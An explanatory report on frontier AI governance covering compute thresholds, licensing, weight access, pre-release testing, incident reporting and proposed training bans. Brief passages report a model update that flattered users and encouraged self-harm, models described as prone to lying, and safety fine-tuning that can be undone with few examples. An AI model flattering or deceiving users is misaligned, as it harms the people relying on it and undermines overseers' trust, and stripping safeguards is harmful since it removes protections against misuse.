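# Who may train, receive, test, report on and restrict frontier AI models: the questions a governance regime must answer

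## What does a frontier AI regime have to decide?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions, translate and analyze data, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job. This breadth is a problem for governments because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. A frontier AI regime is the set of laws, orders and agreements through which governments try to limit the harm from these models without losing the benefits.

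A frontier AI regime has to decide five matters: who may train a model, who may receive a copy of it, who tests it before release and with what power, what the developer must report when something goes wrong, and who may restrict a model that people already use. These follow the stages of a model's development and use, and a government's options change along the way. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the United Kingdom's framework for AI safety. Seven fall under these five matters. The other three concern the level of acceptable risk, liability for harm and the protection of whistleblowers.

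### What a model is and how companies make one

Today's general-purpose models come from deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Data passes through layers of connected units, and the strengths of the connections are the model's weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that before training, the weights are random numbers and the model has no abilities. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the model's errors across an enormous body of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

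Training has two main stages. The first, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of material so that it follows instructions, does better at a particular job or refuses dangerous requests.

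Compute is the computing power that all this uses. Engineers measure it in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the same survey in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At a sustained 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to do that many operations. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

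This spending produces a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and fine-tune it for a small fraction of the original training cost. Much of the difficulty in governing frontier models comes from that difference in cost.

It also explains why safeguards vary so much in strength. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and the tendency to refuse is then stored in the weights. Filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tools that monitor users' accounts, run as separate software around the model. All of these safeguards apply to someone who uses the model through the company's website, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

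### Four ways of using a model

| Way of using the model | Who holds the weights | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer | The developer |
| Remote access to the developer's servers | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
| Remote access through a cloud host | The host, under contract | The host, or the two companies together |
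| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each holder, for that copy only |

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced systems will be used there first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Employees may work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards, and the models often have access to the company's code and training infrastructure. Internal use does not produce the signals that regulators can observe when the public uses a model, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies as one of the gaps in current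 rules.

With remote access, a user sends a request over the internet and receives only the answer. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and fix the model for everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI, which returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

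A model looks much the same to the customer when a cloud host, rather than the model's developer, runs the servers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, a guide for software developers, states that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also says that model providers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, and that an automated system looks for abuse without any person reading what customers write. AWS also sells access to a version of Claude that Anthropic operates. Customers have good reasons, including privacy, to want the host to run the model, but the developer would then presumably need the host's help to withdraw it quickly.

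Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find the file elsewhere. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Researchers have used fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples to undo even protections designed to resist tampering, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Developers are working on sturdier methods, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or confining some abilities to parts of the model that they can withhold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this work promising but not yet demonstrated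 at the scale of frontier models.

Theft can put a model from any other row of the table in roughly the same position as one in the last row. The thief has the weights, as someone who downloads a published model does, but the developer never prepared the stolen model for publication.

### The legal instruments

Governments have seven main instruments for putting their decisions into effect.

- A license is government permission that a company must obtain before it acts.
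- A notification rule requires a company to tell the government about an act, without having to wait for approval.
- An export control restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to other countries or to foreign persons, usually by requiring a license.
- A disclosure duty obliges a developer to give specified information to a regulator or to the public.
- An audit is an examination by independent experts, with access to non-public information, of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard.
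- A corrective order is a binding instruction to change, restrict or withdraw a model.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm that it has caused.

Licensing applies before any harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards. According to Smith, supporters of licensing worry that some models could cause harm too severe to deal with after the fact. A government can also introduce intermediate requirements gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out one such path, in which companies would at first only notify the government of a large training run, later submit an assessment of its risks, and eventually perhaps need approval.

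Disclosure takes less work than an audit but proves less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers describe a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's own rules for it, partly in public documents and partly in private reports to regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot tell outsiders whether to trust a company, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes audits with four levels of assurance, but considers the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

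### One model, from plan to publication

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron and has reserved 100,000 chips at a cloud provider. A regime must decide whether the company needs permission. A government can demand notice, ask for a risk assessment or refuse a license, and it has a practical way to enforce its decision because frontier training depends on a handful of chip manufacturers and a small number of cloud providers. An essay on the legal site Just Security proposes using this dependence to license large training runs. Smith imagines separate licenses for the data center, the training and the deployment.

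Officials cannot yet examine Heron. It has no behavior to test or correct, so they have to judge forecasts, security arrangements and plans. They may stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Smith, who thinks licensing deserves serious consideration, also warns that overly broad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

Four months later the weights exist, and someone must decide who may have them. The company's engineers want to use Heron at once, a cloud host wants to offer it, and a foreign customer asks for its own copy. The government can still set security requirements and control transfers abroad, but it is too late to prevent Heron's abilities from being developed. It must also consider theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but cites research indicating that AI data centers may be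 unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

The company now prepares to sell access to Heron. The regime must decide who tests the model first and whether the tester can block its release. This is the earliest point at which anyone can examine the finished product, and a delay still protects the public. But testing at this stage does nothing about what Heron may have done inside the company in the preceding weeks. A good result also does not prove that Heron is safe, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world, and new tools can make it more capable after testing. In Britain, such testing depends on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the government's testers and the company disagree.

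In Heron's second month on the market, a customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. The company has to know what it must report, to whom and how fast. A report can warn other hospitals and developers, but how useful it is depends on what the company can see. The company may have a record of the attack if the customer used Heron on its servers, but if the customer went through a cloud host, the host may be the only one with a record.

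The government then considers restricting Heron. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do with a model in use: block particular users, limit how much the model produces, remove some of its abilities, prohibit certain applications, or shut it down. A regulator with the power to order such measures could pick a mild one, which matters if emergency services or power companies rely on the model. All of these measures assume the developer still controls access, and O'Brien and colleagues tell developers to take particular care where a partner holds the weights.

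A year later the company publishes Heron's weights, so anyone can now receive them. A government can ask websites to take the file down, prosecute people who misuse it, and help hospitals repair their software, but it cannot recall the model.

### How one answer limits another

A regulator's strong power to withdraw models can become ineffective if the law has no rule about weights. While Heron runs only on its developer's servers, a withdrawal order works within hours. Once a cloud host runs it too, the order must also bind the host. After the weights are published, the developer can comply by closing its service and still leave every downloaded copy running. The order would then take Heron away from customers who used the monitored version and leave it with people who had removed the safeguards.

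When testing becomes compulsory also matters. If the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, a company can avoid it by keeping the model to itself. Even without such a rule, Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hesitate to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. A rule tied to release would not cover those models, which may be the most capable in existence.

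Testers also need to know whether the public will get remote access to the model or its weights. If access is remote, they can count filters and later fixes as some protection. If the weights will be published, they have to assess what the model can do after a hostile user has fine-tuned it. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models and reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. A developer can also offer remote access first and delay publishing the weights until it has seen how people use the model, which is one of the staged strategies that Casper and colleagues discuss.

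Later powers also affect how much a government needs earlier ones. A government that learns of incidents quickly and can have a model withdrawn the same day has less need to license its training, provided that nobody steals the weights and the harm comes slowly enough to interrupt. A government that allows open publication gives up the ability to withdraw the model. It may have good reasons to do so, since open weights let researchers study a model independently, small communities adapt it to their own languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But before the first download, it has to find out what it needs to know about the model.

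## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

Most AI models are too weak to need a safety law, so a law on frontier models must define which ones it covers. Lawmakers can count the compute used in training, measure what the finished model can do, look at the size or spending of the company behind it, or let officials name particular models. The European Union, California and New York all start from training compute and add one or more of the other tests.

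### Whom three laws cover

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, although the company can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*.

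California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from internal use.

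New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 originally applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts both the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Smaller frontier developers have some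 duties, but the bill's fines apply only to large ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The differences are easiest to see in examples. The table assumes that each company offers its model in all three places.

| Model and company | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 x 10^25 FLOP, start-up | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| 2 x 10^26 FLOP, company with $50 million in revenue | Presumed to have systemic risk | Lighter duties |
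| 2 x 10^26 FLOP, company with $5 billion in revenue | Presumed to have systemic risk | All duties |
| 5 x 10^24 FLOP, unusually good at hacking, any company | Commission can designate it | Not covered |

The last row matters most for what follows. Neither state has a way to reach a dangerous model that took little compute to train. (A US executive order of June 2026 relies on a capability threshold instead, but the threshold is classified.)

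### How to count compute

A company can estimate its training compute from two numbers: the model's parameters (N), which are its weights, and the tokens (D), or fragments of text, that it processes in training. The usual formula is

C = 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token.

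Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (4 x 10^13) = 9.6 x 10^25 FLOP

That is almost ten times the EU line and 4 percent below California's. If fine-tuning then adds 10 percent, the total comes to about 1.06 x 10^26, and the model crosses California's line too. California and New York both count fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. The two state laws do not mention synthetic data.

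Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the total and counting only pre-training. They argue that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that a new count for each version would be a heavy burden for little gain, since fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. This was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since moved more of their effort to post-training, and the same paper reports that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A 2025 analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

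The rules also differ on companies that modify another company's model. The EU's guidelines treat the second company as a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model above, that would be 3.2 x 10^25 FLOP. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. SB 53 has no such rule. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside the law. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by fine-tuning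 a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

### What a fixed threshold misses after three years

Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute by improving training methods and data. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 standard tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty, and arrived at somewhat higher rates. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure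 lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by looking only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

These rates compound, so if the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by a factor of r^3 over three years. The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

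| Fall each year | Fall over three years | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^23 FLOP |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 x 10^20 FLOP |

The later model is below California's threshold at all of these rates, and it remains above the EU's only at the slowest. The cost also falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental. If the computation needed for the same ability fell tenfold each year, that ability would cost $70,000 after three years, even if chips became no cheaper.

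There are good reasons to doubt the faster rates. Ho points out that a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model from almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Better data may account for much of the gap, and scale may account for another part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If most of the measured progress consists of gains like this, which appear only in large training runs, a small laboratory cannot get them without a lot of compute, and the bottom rows of the table are too pessimistic. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and its figures for 10^23 are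 extrapolations. It also did not measure improvements in data. The slow end of Ho's range is therefore a safer basis for a law than the fast end. Even that rate, a factor of two a year, is still a problem, because an ability that now takes 4 x 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^26, California's threshold, in two years.

A fixed threshold still catches the newest frontier models. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, and they will stay well above the threshold as long as that trend lasts. The threshold misses later models that need less compute to match an ability the frontier had some years earlier. How much this matters depends on the danger. By then regulators will have seen the ability in large models and may have had time to prepare, for example by getting software flaws repaired. But a model that can help someone make a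 biological weapon is no less dangerous because it is three years behind the frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that thresholds would have to come down as dangerous models need less compute, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train one.

### Reasoning models and distilled models

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it has longer to work. The extra work uses compute at run time, which a training threshold doesn't count. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference about as large as a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-5 took less compute to train, so a ranking by training compute would wrongly place it below GPT-4.5.

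Long reasoning costs money each time a model does it, but this may not limit the danger for long, because run-time compute is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Distillation is a more direct way to get ability with little training compute. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it did, a distilled copy of a 10^26 FLOP model would need only 3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in all three laws.

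The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The legislature dropped this rule in the amendments. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 x 10^24 FLOP and the hypothetical copy would cost roughly $2 million, so the rule would not have covered it either. A lower cost limit would cover the copy, but also many harmless small models that companies distill just to save money.

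### How many models are above each line

As compute becomes cheaper and companies spend more on it, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projection that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

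A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover models that have become ordinary while missing capable ones trained with less compute. Raising it would relieve the companies with ordinary models but exempt more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. GovAI also considers a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could manage that number, but a company could not be certain whether its model was covered without knowing what its competitors had trained.

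Where to set the threshold has been a political question in the EU since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation from the European Parliament, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.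 It was still 10^25 in the text of late July.

### The case for compute, and the case against

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, while it still has time to improve its security. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the company's code or data. Compute is hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least with a given training method. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts universities and small businesses. Benchmark scores have few of these advantages, and a company can't measure them until it has a model to test.

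Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, questions the link between compute and risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Smaller models often outperform larger and older ones, and the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing, so a compute threshold written into law may soon be obsolete. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, also objects that the EU's one-dimensional compute test departs from the principle that law should not favor or penalize a particular technology.

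Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They write that training compute predicts a model's error rate, the error rate predicts its abilities, and the abilities predict its risk, but none of these links is perfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply to Hooker that a threshold only has to be good enough as a first filter. It should determine which models get a closer look, and evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards they need.

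This answers half of the objection. The closer look will show that a harmless model above the line is harmless, after some paperwork, but a dangerous model below the line never gets that look, so the error goes uncorrected. A compute filter therefore needs another way to bring in the models it misses. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate models below the line, but California and New York do not.

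Regulators could use measured capability to decide which models the rules cover if they agreed on how to measure it. In a study for the Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining benchmark scores into a single number and comparing it with a reference model's. They would update the method every six months and add precautions against companies that make a model underperform on purpose. This method would have detected GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5, but it would come too late for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights. For those duties, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the same collection, suggest that companies notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training, and that officials regularly review the compute threshold.

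### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the main trigger for regulation should be a feature of the company rather than the model, such as the company's annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer runs its business as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally. They also argue that training compute is a weaker indicator of a model's ability now that so much of that ability comes from reasoning and post-training.

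The worked example supports the case for a rule based on spending. A company with $5 billion in revenue has no duties under California's SB 53 if its model was trained with 9.6 x 10^25 FLOP, but has every duty in the law if the figure is 1.06 x 10^26, even though its security and staff are the same. A rule based on spending would cover the company in both cases, along with experiments and internal models that never reach a compute threshold.

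The proposal's weakness is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. If distillation and better algorithms keep reducing the cost of a given ability, more such companies will appear, and a spending test will miss them for the same reason a compute test does. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. A company rule could also let the government designate such companies individually, but officials would then have to look for them.

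SB 53's $500 million test counts a company's revenue from everything it sells. A retailer that trained a single frontier model would therefore have all the duties of a large developer, while a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would have only the lighter ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure spending on AI, which New York's original law did in a narrower form. That measure is closer to what a frontier regulator cares about, and it suits duties that concern the whole company, such as security and the control of internal use. Duties to test or describe a particular model still need a rule about which models they cover.

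By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law requires the department to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, and whether outsiders can check. Compute and spending meet both criteria better than benchmark scores do.

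## Should anyone need permission to train a frontier model?

No government appears to have required permission to train a frontier model as of December 2026. The European Union requires notice, China regulates the services that companies launch, and the United States has dropped its federal reporting duty. Some researchers and politicians want to require a license for large training runs, and others want to ban the most capable systems.

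### The nearest things to a license

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to Article 52 on the AI Act Service Desk. This will usually be known before the model meets the test. Training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate the computing power in advance, according to the Act's explanatory note on the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Companies should therefore estimate their total compute before a large run starts, and the duty to notify can arise before the run ends, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

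The early date matters because training is fast. A 29-day run to 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips passes the EU's threshold after about three days. If the two weeks began only when the model crossed the threshold, the Commission might not hear of the model until day 17.

Article 52 requires notice, but it gives the Commission no power to refuse or delay the training. A company that fails to rebut the presumption of systemic risk takes on extra duties.

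China's rules apply once a developer offers a service to the public. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also cover training to some extent, because providers must use lawful sources of data and explain those sources to inspectors. But a developer could train a model of any size for its own use without filing anything under the measures.

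In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to report who held the weights and the results of safety tests. It did not require them to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the executive order of June 2026 states that it creates no licensing requirement. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

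### How a training license would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing. It distinguishes a license to deploy a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop one. Development licenses are less common, but they exist where the work itself is dangerous. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

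No country has a full procedure of this kind for AI, but the proposals contain most of the parts. A company that plans to train Heron, the imaginary model, on 100,000 chips would apply for a license before training began, with a plan stating where the chips are, how much compute it expects to use and what the model is for. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would require such a plan before development and a separate approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The license could cover Heron alone or, as Anderljung and colleagues note, the company as a whole.

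Officials would then need evidence they can judge before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a risk assessment before each new training run and security measures that can protect the model from theft. The company could add test results from its previous model and small trial versions of Heron.

If officials approved the plan, they would attach conditions. They might require a register of safety incidents, restrict who can use Heron inside the company, and set points at which training stops for tests. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, regulators may soon need independent evaluations throughout training and audits of data centers. A license for the first 5 x 10^25 FLOP, for example, would require the company to stop after about two weeks and show its results before continuing.

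Inspectors would check that the company kept to the plan. The Sanders and Casar bill would give the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

Officials could refuse the application, or ask the company to improve its security and apply again. They could also withdraw the license partway through training if a test revealed a dangerous ability. Some version of the weights would exist by then, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the company must delete them, retrain the model or keep it in secure storage. The company would also need a deadline for the officials' decision and a right of appeal, since its chips cost money while it waits.

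### Proposals to cap or prohibit training

Under a licensing system, officials must still decide how much training to allow. Some proposals set a fixed limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide policy to prevent training runs above a critical threshold. Governments could enforce it by restricting access to chips through licenses and export controls, or through built-in hardware controls that determine who can operate very large clusters.

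*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces these limits. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models could keep improving within the cap.

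The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would rule out training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 x 10^24 FLOP) or gpt-oss-120b (about 5 x 10^24), although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues choose such a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They accept large losses, including the benefits of better AI and the American lead, because AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would be unacceptable. They write that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

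Calls to prohibit such systems have wider support than this treaty does. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both.

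The bill Sanders and Casar unveiled in September would make the second demand law. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had written safety rules. Individuals who break the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

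The bill's definitions may cover more than its sponsors intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This could describe models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. Scher and colleagues describe current models as prone to lying to their users. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but Congress would need narrower definitions to ensure that.

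Its prospects are uncertain. Democrats won a majority in Congress in November 2026, and Wilkins reports growing support for the bill, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will back it. President Trump, who could veto it, told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A bipartisan alternative from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would not restrict training. It would require developers to comply with an evaluation program before deploying an advanced system, and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation.

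### The arguments for and against

Licensing is easier when there are few applicants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training if costs keep rising. A licensing office that received about a dozen applications a year could study each one closely, although a fixed compute threshold would bring in more applications over time.

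Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for starting at the training stage. Thieves may steal a model before its release, and employees and paid testers may use it before the public does. Some developers may never release a model widely and instead use it to create other products. A license for deployment would come too late in each case. One reply is that governments can regulate security and internal use without requiring permission, and California already requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. But a report cannot undo a theft, and a training license lets officials check security before there is a model to steal, even without knowing what the model will be able to do.

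Supporters also argue that later controls may fail, because tests can miss a dangerous ability and nobody can recall published weights. Opponents can answer that early controls can also be misapplied, and that delaying a harmless model delays its benefits. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if the harm would come slowly enough to interrupt, but not if a single failure could kill many people. Similarly, Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. In 2023, they thought that licensing existing models could be excessive.

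Any licensing office that has only forecasts to go on faces a serious problem, because a company that disagrees with a refusal can fairly ask what evidence supports it. Scher and colleagues start from the same uncertainty and reach the opposite conclusion, that the limit should be low. A middle course is to approve the run in stages, basing each decision on tests of the partly trained model. This replaces some guesswork with measurement, but it would not reveal abilities that appear only after fine-tuning or when users combine the model with new tools.

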